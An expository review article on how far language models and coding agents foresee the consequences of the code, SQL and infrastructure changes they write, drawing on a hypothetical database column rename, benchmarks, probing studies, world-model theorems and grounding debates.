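# What Language Models Know About the Real-World Effects of Technical Changes

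## What it means to know what a technical change does

Large language models write program code, configuration files, shell commands and database changes, and much of what they write passes testing. These are technical artefacts, meaning texts that a machine will act on. An artefact's consequences are whatever changes in the running system, and outside it, once somebody executes or deploys it. Researchers disagree about how far a model that can write an artefact also represents its consequences. The question has become practical because people increasingly let models make the changes themselves.

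A hypothetical online shop has a database table of orders with a column called `total`. Nobody can remember whether it includes tax, so a developer asks a model to rename the column to `total_gross`. The model writes one line of SQL, the standard language for querying and changing databases: `ALTER TABLE orders RENAME COLUMN total TO total_gross`. It also updates every mention of the old name in the repository where the website team keeps its code. The SQL is valid and the repository's tests pass, so the change goes live on Monday afternoon.

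At two in the morning a report that the finance team keeps in a different repository queries the database for `total`, gets an error and stops. On Tuesday somebody notices and follows the model's rollback plan, which is to restore the copy of the database that the deployment tool saved just before the change. The report works again, and every order that customers placed since Monday afternoon is gone. (Renaming the column back would have kept them. It just wasn't the plan.)

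### Levels of correctness

Whether the model got the change right depends on where one stops checking.

| Level | What has to hold | The rename |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | The database can parse the statement | Right |
| Schema | Everything the statement refers to exists, and the new name is free | Right |
| Local tests | The edited repository's own tests pass | Right |
| Deployment | The change runs on the live system and the new code starts | Right, perhaps with some errors on the way |
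| Intended behaviour | The system does what the person who asked for the change wanted | Right: the name is now clear |
| Dependants | Nothing that relied on the old state breaks | Wrong: the report fails |
| Restart | The result still holds after a service or machine restarts | Right: the database stores the new name permanently |
| Recoverability | People can get the earlier state back at a loss they can accept | Wrong by Tuesday |

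The "errors on the way" are a known problem. *Avoiding downtime in migrations*, part of the software company GitLab's engineering documentation, warns that renaming a column the ordinary way requires downtime, because an application may go on using the old name during or after the migration (a scripted change to a database's structure). Copies of the shop's website that still run Monday morning's code will keep requesting `total` until the new code replaces them.

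The broken report is the more interesting failure because even careful work inside the website's repository would not have revealed it. *Software World Models* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies changes of this kind and calls the components that a change breaks its blast set. In the paper's simulated company systems, renaming a column breaks the other services that read it, and a broken service's own tests catch the fault 12% of the time. The researchers chose that rate as a setting, so it is not evidence of how often real companies miss such faults. *Not Your Usual Type(s)* (2026), a paper on data pipelines, reports that avoidable mismatches between what one step produces and what the next expects have been a recurring class of failure across millions of production jobs.

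Engineers also use a looser term, blast radius, for how far the effects of a change or a mistake can spread. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) turns it into a number. For an action $a$ on some service, take every service $s$ within a fixed number of steps of it in the dependency graph (the map of which components use which), and add up

$$B(a) = \sum_{s} w(s)\, p(s \mid a)$$

Here $w(s)$ is the request rate of service $s$, scaled to between 0 and 1, and $p(s \mid a)$ is the estimated probability that action $a$ degrades the service. The estimate is the fraction of simulated time in which the service's error rate has risen by more than five percentage points or its 99th-percentile response time has risen by more than 50%.

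In the rename example, the finance report makes only one query a night, so its $w$ is close to zero and its failure adds almost nothing to $B$. If the graph has no link between the report and the orders table, the failure adds zero. This is a sensible way to count harm when the concern is a website outage, but the finance team would give the failure more weight.

A change can become harder to undo over time. Restoring the saved copy one minute after the rename would have erased a minute of orders, but by Tuesday it would erase a night of them. Teams usually avoid this problem by replacing the one-line rename with a process that the database company PlanetScale describes as expand, migrate and contract. They add the new column beside the old one, move data and programs across to it, and drop the old column last. At each step the team can go back without losing data, and the finance report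 would have kept working until the old column was dropped.

### How a change reaches the live system

A model by itself only produces text, such as SQL that the shop's developer could copy out of a chat window and run herself. An agent is a model running in a loop: it issues a command, reads the output, and issues another until it judges the job finished. The harness is the software around the model that runs those commands, feeds back the results and enforces permissions. *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that work through a command line, stresses that commands alter persistent state and that an agent's behaviour comes from the model, the harness and the environment together. So whether the rename runs before any human has looked at it depends at least as much on the harness as on the model.

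Careful teams try a change in staging, a trial copy of the system, before they make it in production, the live system that users depend on. How much staging helps depends on how closely it resembles production. The shop's staging copy has an orders table but no nightly finance report, because its orders are fake and finance doesn't need a summary of them, so the rename passes there too.

A dry run reports what a change would do without making it. For the rename, it would accurately report in a single line that one column will get a new name, but this would not help the finance team.

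Engineers can also define servers, networks and access rights in text files, a practice called infrastructure as code. A tool such as Terraform or CloudFormation then creates or changes the real cloud resources to match the files, so a mistake in one can delete a real database. According to *Multi-Agent Code-Orchestrated Generation for Reliable Infrastructure-as-Code* (2025), a model writing these files has to turn a request in ordinary language into something deployable, while satisfying strict schemas and getting the references between resources right.

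### What the benchmarks score

The best-known coding benchmarks only measure whether code passes tests. HumanEval and MBPP check whether a single generated function passes a held-out test suite, and SWE-bench checks whether a patch fixes a real bug in a real repository (Bogomolov and Zharov, *Towards Evaluation of Implicit Software World Models in Coding LLMs*, 2026). The most quoted version, SWE-bench Verified, consists of 500 bug fixes from twelve popular Python repositories, according to Epoch AI. Model announcements routinely reported scores on it until February 2026, when OpenAI, which had published it, withdrew its support. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to contamination, meaning that benchmark material had leaked into models' training data.

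A test suite is also only a rough stand-in for intended behaviour, since it can reject correct changes and accept flawed ones. OpenAI has since pointed out that a proposed change's tests can be too strict because they were written to validate one particular solution. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four active maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified repositories review 296 AI-written changes, and found that many that passed the benchmark's tests would not have been accepted into the project. One of the reasons a maintainer could give was "Patch breaks other code", a problem that an automated grader detects only if a test covers it.

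Work on infrastructure as code separates more of the levels. In *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025) scored model-written templates on 153 real-world scenarios for syntax, deployment, user intent and security. Even with a framework that fed deployment errors back to the model for repair, only 25.2% of the templates matched what the user wanted and 8.4% passed the security checks. The percentages have surely changed since those 2025 models, but the levels still need separate scores because a template can deploy successfully and build the wrong thing. *Specification-Driven DevOps for Multi-Service Environments* (2026) cites that gap as its reason for measuring functional correctness and fidelity to intent separately.

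Agent benchmarks check the state of a system after the agent has finished. According to the comparison in *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), Terminal-Bench applies task-specific checks, DevOps-Gym scores building, monitoring, fixing and testing, and SREGym scores whether the agent diagnosed and mitigated an incident in a live system. InfraBench itself goes further along the list of levels. Depending on the task, it checks the system immediately, under continued load, after a restart, and again for leftovers the agent should have cleaned up.

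Eighteen pairings of a model with an agent program, tested on 12 tasks, passed 91.5% of the functional checks, 80.9% of the durability checks and 38.9% of the cleanup checks. The three figures cover different sets of checks, and all the cleanup checks come from two tasks, so they don't measure how the same repairs hold up over time. In a restart failure, for example, an agent might repair a network by changing its live settings but never write them to the configuration file, so the fault returns at the next reboot.

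*NetAgentBench* (Twabi, Ding and Kondo, 2026) tests something close to the restart level: whether a configuration stays correct when someone applies it a second time. Its example is a short list of router commands that silences every interface and then switches one back on. This is harmless on a fresh router, but a working router briefly stops sending the signals that keep its link to a neighbour alive, and the link can drop. A grader that compared the commands with a reference answer would mark them correct.

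The benchmarks cover dependants and recoverability least. InfraBench sometimes checks that existing data are intact and that neighbouring machines are still reachable, and Su and colleagues mainly measure damage to other components. But none of these benchmarks separately scores the shop's Tuesday problem, where the change was reversible in principle but reversing it did the worst damage. Gao and colleagues list rollback among the checks for tasks they have not yet built.

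### Four abilities

Even if no finance report had existed and the rename had gone perfectly, it would still be unclear what the model knew, because "knowing what a change does" covers at least four abilities: writing the artefact, predicting its effect, explaining that effect to a person, and using the prediction to decide what to do next.

A model can write correct code without predicting its effects. In the shop example, the model wrote flawless SQL, but if someone had then asked it which programs would fail, it might well have named three files in the website's repository, all of which it had just fixed. Bogomolov and Zharov distinguish the two abilities for this reason. In code generation benchmarks, the model writes a program, while in execution prediction benchmarks, it is given a program and predicts what will happen when it runs.

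Good predictions would require a world model, which is whatever inside a system lets it predict the next state of an environment from the present state and an action. Bogomolov and Zharov use "software world model" for the version that covers software in operation. They call it implicit if a model learned it from ordinary training on code, and explicit if someone trained a model for the purpose. They say most existing tests cover only the flow of control through short programs. A full evaluation would also cover how builds resolve their dependencies, how test suites react to a change, how deployed services behave, and how concurrent processes interleave. The finance report falls within this larger, mostly unmeasured part.

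Predicting a change's effects and explaining them are also separate abilities, and a model can have either without the other. The predictor that Su and colleagues trained returns a structured record: the identifiers of the services that will break, a label for whether the repository's tests will notice, and the kind of dependency responsible. A harness can use that record directly, but a manager deciding whether to approve the rename needs to be told that tomorrow's revenue report won't arrive, and that reverting the change by then will lose a night of orders. A model can also write a fluent paragraph about how renaming columns may affect downstream consumers and why one should always take a backup, all of which applies to any column rename, without predicting what this one will do.

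Then there is acting on the prediction. Su and colleagues give a simple rule for it. If $\beta$ is the probability that a dependent component breaks, update that component before making the change whenever

$$\beta > \frac{c_{\text{act}}}{c_{\text{dmg}}}$$

where $c_{\text{act}}$ is the cost of the update and $c_{\text{dmg}}$ the cost of leaving the component broken. At the prices in their experiments, 0.05 and 0.25, the threshold is 20%. An agent that puts the chance of the finance report failing at 60%, writes as much in its notes, and runs the migration anyway has made a good prediction and wasted it.

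An agent can also avoid an accident without foreseeing it. One that always uses expand, migrate and contract, out of something like habit, would have kept the report running for the time being without knowing it existed. So whether a model has caused accidents in live systems is weak evidence of whether it can predict consequences.

### Grounding, and four views

An older philosophical question underlies this one. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad asked how symbols could mean anything to the system that manipulates them. He compared the difficulty to learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more symbols. How the problem applies to language models is still disputed. Harnad (2024), in *Language Writ Large*, holds that ChatGPT lacks the direct sensory and motor contact that would connect its words to things. Coelho Mollo (2023),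 in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argues that some models trained on human feedback already have the right causal relations to the world, and that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. Technical changes raise a narrower question about the link between an artefact, such as the line of SQL, and what happens when it runs.

People who work on the narrower question hold roughly four views. The first is that learning to write working code teaches a model what code does, so a model good enough to write the migration should have a fair idea of what migrations break. The second, in line with an older argument that form alone cannot teach meaning, is that models follow patterns in text and their predictions will fail where a program's wording doesn't match its behaviour. The third is that models mostly have the general knowledge but lack the local facts. A model may know that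 renames break reports but have no way of knowing that this company has such a report. Fourth, many engineers would say that it hardly matters what the model knows, because somebody should test the change on a realistic copy of the system, including the finance report, before applying it to the real orders.

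## The case that learning to write code teaches what code does

The optimistic view is that language models learn what code does because they are trained mostly to predict the next piece of a text. Suppose an online tutorial sets `x` to 3, adds 4, prints `x` and then shows the output. There are far too many short programs like this to memorise, but a model that tracks the values of variables can predict the output of nearly all of them. Models can learn larger effects the same way. A repository's history might contain a commit (a saved change) that renames a column and, a day later, another titled "fix revenue report after orders rename". A model that has learned what renames tend to break will give the second title a higher probability than one that hasn't, and training rewards that.

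Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) make this argument for code models in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*. They add that later stages of training often reward code that compiles and passes its tests.

Still, this only shows that knowledge of effects would be useful. Training might instead produce a shortcut that works nearly as well. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a network on programs that set variables to numbers or to other variables, so that finding a value could mean following a chain of up to four assignments past irrelevant ones. The network first predicted numbers at random, then learned a shortcut that favoured assignments early in the program, and only later learned a mechanism that followed the chain. Training presumably replaced the shortcut because it kept giving wrong answers on the training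 programs. Ordinary training text may not penalise every shortcut so reliably.

### A robot on a grid

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, looked inside a model for knowledge of what code does. They used Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid, and kept only five commands: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. Each training example had five pairs of before-and-after grids, followed by a program that turns every "before" into its "after". The model saw 500,000 programs of six to ten commands, at most 4% of the roughly 12 million possible ones. It never saw the grid partway through a program.

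By the end of training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of grids. Jin and Rinard tested whether, while writing, it kept track of where the robot would be after each command. They trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict a fact from a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. These probes predicted the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether it faced an obstacle. The most powerful kind, a two-layer network, scored 82.3% on a combined measure of the three.

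This method can mislead because the probe also learns. If the hidden states contained only a list of the commands so far, a probe trained on the right answers might learn to execute the commands itself, and its success would be wrongly attributed to the model. To test for this, Jin and Rinard kept the same programs and hidden states but worked out where the robot would have gone if "left" meant right and "right" meant left, then trained new probes to report that. If the hidden states are only a list of commands, the new probes should do as well as the originals, because the swapped language is no harder to execute. They also tried a version that reassigned all five commands.

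| Probe | Real meanings | Left and right swapped | All commands reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One-layer network | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer network | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The probes did worse under both false meanings, so the hidden states do seem to contain something about the real path, but it is hard to say how much. The strongest probe scored less than two points lower under the swap. That could happen even if the model tracks the robot well, because a probe that can read the real path can get much of the swapped one by reflecting it. The larger drops in the last column may occur because there is more to keep track of in the reassigned version, where every command moves or turns the robot. In the real language, two of the five commands only handle markers.

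A separate check provides evidence against memorisation. Every training program had at least six commands, so the training text never showed where a robot ends up after three. The two-layer probe still got the position after three commands right about 80% of the time.

The evidence that the model represented the robot's future states is weak. Jin and Rinard trained probes to predict the robot's state one or two commands ahead, and compared their accuracy with that of assuming the state would not change. Every probe was less accurate than that assumption at one command ahead. At two commands ahead, the best probe was more accurate, at 77.3% compared with 75.6%.

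This is early work on a model with 350 million parameters, in a language without loops or conditions. Every training program came with five worked examples of its effects, which is more than most code on the internet has. Still, the work shows that training on text alone can produce some internal record of what a program does, which sceptics had doubted.

### Probes in models that edit real software

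Silva and colleagues applied the method to tasks much closer to the work people now give agents. They ran two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, on the bugs in SWE-bench Verified and on SWE-bench Pro, a similar benchmark that covers more programming languages. They saved the hidden states from 22,714 attempts and tested the code after each edit. They then trained linear probes on the hidden states to predict whether the code parsed, whether it passed the benchmark's tests, whether it failed fewer tests than at the start, and whether it failed any test it had previously passed.

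The last of these comes closest to the finance report because it concerns damage to something the agent was not trying to change. Silva and colleagues score their probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The probe on Laguna reached 0.75 for newly broken tests on SWE-bench Pro. The best score for whether all the tests passed was 0.83, with Qwen. Probes trained on one benchmark also kept much of their accuracy on the other.

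The control here is weaker than Jin and Rinard's. Silva and colleagues retrained the probes on shuffled labels and got 0.5, which shows that the probes were not fitting noise but doesn't rule out that they were detecting something shallow. An agent that has just run tests has the results in its context, so a probe may be detecting what the terminal printed, or signs that the task is hard and the agent is struggling.

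They also report that probes could predict the outcome of edits up to about 25 steps before the agent made them, though only weakly at that distance. On Laguna, the AUC for passing all the tests fell from about 0.82 to 0.65 on SWE-bench Pro, and from 0.77 to 0.55 on Verified. Some of this may not be foresight, because the code will often be the same 25 steps later. The median attempt had 52 steps and only two edits, and the researchers let each version of the code keep its label until the next edit.

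Results on the values inside running programs are mixed. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, focused on whether models that give a wrong answer still represent the right one internally. In six models that had to follow a variable through purpose-built Python programs, probes found the correct value about six to nine times as often as a random pick from the values in play. In four code models tested on real Python functions, the probes did no better than a random pick from the values visible in the prompt. In another task, tracking the contents of boxes, probes were much better at reading what the text first put in a box than what the box ended up holding. Ravulapalli and Chadha attribute these failures to the limits of their method, since the tests had too few errors to study or included the answer in the prompt. That explanation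 is fair, but it means the evidence that models track values in real code still comes mostly from Silva and colleagues' probes.

A probe may also find a fact that the model can't use. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026), a study of how models reason about code, points out that recovering an answer from a hidden state doesn't establish that the model's remaining computation could recover it. Execution-prediction tests avoid this problem because the model has to give the answer itself.

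### A theorem about competent agents

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of multi-step goals, the information needed to predict its environment can be extracted from its choices alone, without access to its internals.

They assume an environment with finitely many states. An action taken in a given state leads to each possible next state with some probability $p$ that doesn't change over time. The agent can see the whole state, has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. The goal's depth is the length of its longest sequence. The agent must also be competent, meaning that on every goal of depth up to $n$, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$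 times that of the best possible agent.

Under these assumptions, anyone who can query the agent's choices can compute an estimate of each $p$, with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The method offers the agent bets. Suppose a server keeps crashing and sometimes recovers after a restart. The agent can meet its goal in either of two ways: over the next 100 restarts, get at most $r$ recoveries, or get more than $r$. Its first action commits it to one of them. If the server usually recovers and $r$ is 20, a competent agent will bet on "more than 20". As $r$ increases, the agent eventually switches to "at most $r$". An ideal agent switches at the median number of recoveries, so a switch at around 90 means that the chance of recovery is about 90%. A merely good agent switches near the median, which makes the estimate less precise. Repeating this for every state,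 action and outcome gives the whole transition model without restarting any servers.

The result does not apply to agents with only one-step goals. An agent that only has to get the server running with its next action needs to know that restarting is better than waiting. It doesn't need to know whether restarting works 90% of the time or 30%, because it would restart either way. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can extract a useful bound on the probabilities from an agent that is optimal only at such goals. A chatbot that writes one SQL statement and then stops seems closer to this kind of agent than to the general one.

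The error bound also allows some ignorance that matters for live systems. An agent with a depth of 101 and a $\delta$ of 0.1 would be impressive. For an outcome with a 50% chance, its estimate is within 7.5 percentage points. For an outcome with a 1% chance, it is within 1.5 points, so the agent could behave exactly as if the outcome never happened. Many outages are rare transitions, which Richens and colleagues say an imperfect agent need not learn.

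In a small simulation with 20 states and five actions, the researchers recovered accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals. So the result may largely hold for agents that are good only on average.

### Where a coding agent departs from the assumptions

An agent working for the online shop doesn't see the whole state. Su and colleagues model this situation by giving their agent a dependency graph with some links missing and no access to the other components' code. The agent learns whether a component still works only when something runs it. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to partly observed environments and to agents that act partly at random, though the estimates for random agents are less accurate. Even with this extension, if two companies look identical from inside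 the website's repository and only one has a nightly finance report, an agent can learn from the repository at most how common such reports are. Su and colleagues similarly show that any prediction based only on the visible graph and the change has a minimum error, which depends on how much outcomes differ among systems that share that graph.

The assumption that the agent can get from any state to any other is a bigger problem because it excludes irreversible mistakes. Once the rollback had erased Monday night's orders, with no other copy, no sequence of commands could restore them. The proof works only if the agent can return to the same state repeatedly, and a database administrator might say that the cases worth worrying about are the ones where it can't.

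Real systems also change while the agent works on them, because other people deploy things.

The theorem also requires the agent to be competent from the start, since in the betting procedure it has to choose before it has seen a single restart. A coding agent can usually try something, see what happens and adjust. An agent that learns everything this way may be very useful, but it lacks the competence the theorem assumes, so we can't use the theorem to infer what it knew in advance. The theorem therefore supports the optimistic view only for goals that an agent handles well without practice.

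### Long tasks, and whether trial and error explains them

Many people find the performance of current agents more persuasive than any theorem. The METR update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025, the time horizon was about an hour on tasks that mostly involve software. By November 2026, publicly available models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

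An agent probably couldn't complete long tasks without knowing what its commands do. If a task takes 200 steps that all have to be right, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about 13% of them. To finish half, it would need to get each step right more than 99.6% of the time, unless it can notice and repair its mistakes.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that tasks a computer can grade are more clear-cut than real work, so these figures overstate what agents can do. He has a point. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Both ranges are far below 27 hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing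 code for the systems that serve models to users, the listed task closest to changing a live service. But the completion rate for two-to-four-hour tasks was 23% in March, and even by these lower estimates, agents do hours of varied technical work without help.

The more serious objection is that models complete coding tasks by noticing and repairing errors, without any foresight. Richens and colleagues cite the roboticist Rodney Brooks for a related idea, that the world is its own best model. An agent that can run a command and see the result may not need to predict it. Suppose a task involves 50 decisions with ten options each. If the environment shows immediately whether each choice was right, an agent that knows nothing needs at most 500 tries. If it shows only at the end whether all 50 were right, the agent might need $10^{50}$. Blind trial and error can therefore work very well, but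 only when feedback comes early.

An agent that tries ten options still has to come up with them. A bug fix could be any text, so an agent that proposes a handful of candidates, one of which works, has already ruled out nearly everything. The agents that Silva and colleagues studied made a median of two edits per attempt. Not all of those attempts succeeded, and the agents spent many of the other steps reading files and running tests, but two edits are few for a blind search. Someone who thinks that models follow text patterns will say that the short list comes from resemblance to earlier fixes, and counting edits can't settle that. An agent also has to interpret feedback. The error "column total does not exist" helps only if the agent can connect it with a rename it made an hour ago.

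This seems right, and it makes pure trial and error an unlikely explanation of how agents complete long tasks. But it supports only the claim that agents know about effects that appear while they are still working. An agent on a benchmark task can usually break something, read the error and try again. At the shop, the error appears at two in the morning in a program the agent has never seen, hours after the agent has reported the job finished. An agent with a time horizon of 27 hours could still fail to expect that error.

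## The case that models follow text patterns instead of execution

The sceptical view starts from a language model's training data. Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system that learns from form alone cannot learn meaning. They define form as the observable marks or sounds of a language, and meaning as the relation between form and something outside the language. For an English sentence, this is what the speaker wants to communicate, and for a Java program, it is the function from inputs to outputs.

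Their best-known illustration is an octopus that taps the telegraph cable between two people stranded on separate islands. It learns to predict their replies, then cuts the cable and takes one person's place. It handles small talk well, but when the other person writes that a bear is chasing her and asks what she can build from some sticks, it can't give a useful answer because it has never had any way to connect the words "bear" and "stick" with actual bears and sticks.

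Bender and Koller also imagine training a model on all the valid Java on GitHub, with no compiler and no examples of inputs and outputs, and then asking it to run a program. They agree that this request is ridiculous, and say that is their point. The bare line `c = a + b` looks the same whether `+` adds or subtracts, and so do a billion more lines like it.

### What an assertion adds

Real Java code contains some examples of inputs and outputs, because programmers write tests. Bender and Koller accept that a learner might get the meaning of Java from these tests if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. They call this partial grounding.

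In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) asked how much a system could learn about meaning from text alone. They started with assertions, which are lines that stop a program unless some condition holds, as in `x = 3; assert x == 3`. Programmers mostly write assertions that they expect to pass, so a system that reads enough of them could learn what assignment does without running any code.

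To find the limits of this, Merrill and colleagues imagine a learner with more help than any collection of code could give. It can pick any two expressions $e$ and $e'$ and any surrounding code $\kappa$, and ask whether the two have the same value there:

$$A(e, e' \mid \kappa) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } e \text{ and } e' \text{ have the same value in } \kappa \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

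After a finite number of questions, the learner has to write down a representation of each expression. A separate procedure, which can't ask any questions, must then be able to tell from two representations whether the expressions are equal in any given context.

This works if an expression has the same value wherever it appears, as in plain arithmetic. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order and checks whether each one equals, say, `2+6`. It stops at the first match and records its position in the list. For both `2+6` and `5+3` it stops at `8`, so both get the same number.

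It can fail once the value depends on context. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of small languages that are ordinary Python except for a hidden constant `M`, which could be any whole number or infinity. The programs check whether a number `n` is less than `M`. Suppose the learner asks about 10, then 1,000, then a million, and the check is true each time. `M` might be infinite, or it might be 1,000,001. However many numbers the learner asks about, `M` could be one more than the largest.

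Something similar could happen at the online shop. If the server rejects uploads above a certain size, but every test in the repository uploads a small picture, the tests are all consistent with no limit.

The theorem is narrower than the paper's title might suggest. It requires the learner to be right about every number, however large. If the learner only has to be right for numbers up to a million, it can find the limit by repeated halving in about 20 questions. Anyone who knows Python and the value of `M` can run all of these programs, so the learner is missing only one number, and the theorem doesn't show that text can't teach what `<` does. However, the proof leaves out user input and environment variables, which are common in real programs. Merrill and colleagues expect that including them would make the learner's task harder.

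### What models now train on

Models today train on more than code alone. Their training text also includes tests, logs, tutorials that show a program's output, and bug reports that pair a command with the error it caused. In 2021, Potts, Icard and colleagues already thought scepticism about what future models could understand might be premature, since nobody had a definitive argument either way (*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*).

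Developers have also begun to train models on what happens when code runs. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists several such projects, including NExT, which teaches a model to reason about records of a program's execution. Bender and Koller say that a system could learn meaning from data that go beyond form, to the extent that the data contain that meaning. So their argument, taken strictly, doesn't apply to the models that people now use to change live systems.

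Models could still, as an empirical matter, have mostly learned what usually happens when code looks a certain way, even if they learned it from all this evidence about execution. If so, their predictions should go wrong when a program doesn't behave the way its appearance suggests, and researchers can write such programs.

### Changing what the symbols mean

Thimmaiah and colleagues tested this by changing the rules of a programming language. Their benchmark, PLSemanticsBench, uses a cut-down version of C with little beyond whole-number variables, arithmetic, conditions and loops. The prompt contains a program and the complete rules of the language, with an instruction to use only those rules.

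The rules are written in two notations. Small-step operational semantics has 78 rules, each covering one small step. Adding two numbers takes one rule to evaluate the left side, another for the right side and a third for the sum. The other notation, from a tool called the K framework, has 36 coarser rules, including a single rule for addition.

In the main task, the model predicts the final value of every variable. In another, it lists the rules that a single statement uses, in order. In the hardest, it gives the whole run, including every rule used and the values of the variables after each step.

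The altered rules come in two versions. One swaps the meanings of familiar operators, so `+` subtracts and `-` adds, `*` divides and `/` multiplies, `<` means "greater than", and so on. The other replaces every operator and keyword with a character from Caucasian Albanian, an ancient script that rarely appears in text.

Here is a shortened version of a program from the paper:

```
int n;
n = 1;
while (n < 5) {
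    n = (n + 1);
};
```

Under the ordinary rules, the loop runs four times and `n` ends at 5. Under the swapped rules, the loop runs only while `n` is greater than 5. It never starts, and `n` stays at 1. A model that forgot both changes would answer 5. One that remembered the new `+` but forgot the new `<` would count down from 1 for ever. (The benchmark does let a model answer that a program never ends.)

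The table gives the percentage of programs for which a model using the small-step rules got every final value right. People wrote the programs, which have a median length of 19 lines, and the researchers replaced the variable names with random strings.

| Model | Ordinary meanings | Swapped meanings | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, told to reason step by step | 77% | 2% | 48% |
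| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 95% | 3% | 77% |
| QwQ 32B | 98% | 7% | 86% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 63% | 95% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 79% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 98% | 100% |

The low scores aren't due to the notation. In a separate multiple-choice test, most of the models matched rules to their descriptions almost perfectly, including the altered rules. The last column also shows that they could often apply a new rule to a symbol that had no earlier meaning. The DeepSeek model did so for 77% of programs, but for only 3% when the symbol already meant something else, probably because the old meaning interfered.

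Step-by-step reasoning raised Llama's score from 25% to 77% under the ordinary rules but did not help under the swapped rules, where the score fell from 5% to 2%. Presumably Llama still used the ordinary meanings when it wrote out each step.

Scores also depend heavily on how the rules are written. With the K rules, QwQ scored 71% under swapped meanings instead of 7%, while o3-mini scored 41% instead of 63%. I would be wary of any single number for how well a model follows the rules it is given.

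Swapping the meanings barely affected Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, on these short programs, and newer models probably match or beat it. But on randomly generated programs with a median of nearly 800 lines, the swap cut Gemini's score from 69% to 39% with the small-step rules and to 26% with the K rules.

Those random programs are also the best evidence in the benchmark against the sceptical view. Software generated them, so they have no recognisable purpose and no model can have seen them before. Running one typically involves 86 assignments. With ordinary meanings and no rules in the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro got every final value right in 73% of them, and GPT-5-mini in 57%. Following text patterns could explain these results only if the patterns included keeping track of values through dozens of assignments, which is most of what people mean by execution.

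Every model scored low on writing out the whole run. Only four scored above zero, and the best result was 35%. Thimmaiah and colleagues count this as a failure to keep following rules, and it is, but it is weak evidence that old meanings interfered. With the small-step rules, Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better under the altered meanings (35%) than the ordinary ones (32%). GPT-5-mini predicted the final values perfectly under ordinary meanings but got only 17% of the full runs right. One wrong rule number makes the whole answer wrong, so much of the failure may be clerical error.

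### Predicting whether a program will run

In a follow-up study, *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) used the same language and the same altered rules, but the model only had to say whether a program would run successfully and, if not, which rule it would break. They took 491 working programs and made five broken copies of each. The faults were a `break` outside a loop, a `continue` outside a loop, a division by zero, a remainder after division by zero, and the use of an undeclared variable.

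On short programs with ordinary meanings, the strongest open-weight models tested were nearly perfect. With the small-step rules, the distilled DeepSeek model scored 98% on these programs, but only 71% when the meanings were swapped and 88% when the symbols were unfamiliar.

Most of these faults have nothing to do with the swapped operators, so the score of 71% is not directly comparable with the 3% in the table above. A `break` outside a loop, for example, is an error whatever `+` means. The exception is division by zero, because `*` is now the symbol that divides. Those programs make up a sixth of the set, so a model that got all of them wrong and everything else right would score 83%. The three best models scored between 71% and 81% on short programs with swapped meanings, and Marinov and colleagues report that accuracy on division by zero did fall. Much of the overall drop may therefore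 come from division by zero.

The most common mistake was to say that a broken program would run. On programs that a model had translated from C++, this accounted for 695 of the DeepSeek model's 822 errors. Five-sixths of the programs are broken, so even a model with no bias towards predicting that tests pass would make this mistake far more often than the opposite one. The scoring is also strict. In one case the DeepSeek model correctly identified a remainder after division by zero but got no credit because it cited rule 24 instead of rule 23.

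### Misleading comments

Few teams would redefine `+` as subtraction throughout a live system, but many live systems contain comments that have been out of date for years. In *CodeCrash*, Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models 1,279 Python programs and asked what each program would return. They then changed the text of the programs without changing the correct answers, and ran the altered programs to confirm this.

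| Change to the program | Average drop, synthetic programs | Average drop, programs people wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral names such as `Var_1` | 2.4 points | 8.2 points |
| Comments that contradict the code | 12.0 points | 16.0 points |
| Printed messages that contradict the code | 12.3 points | 15.0 points |
| A plausible but wrong hint about the result | 7.1 points | 17.8 points |

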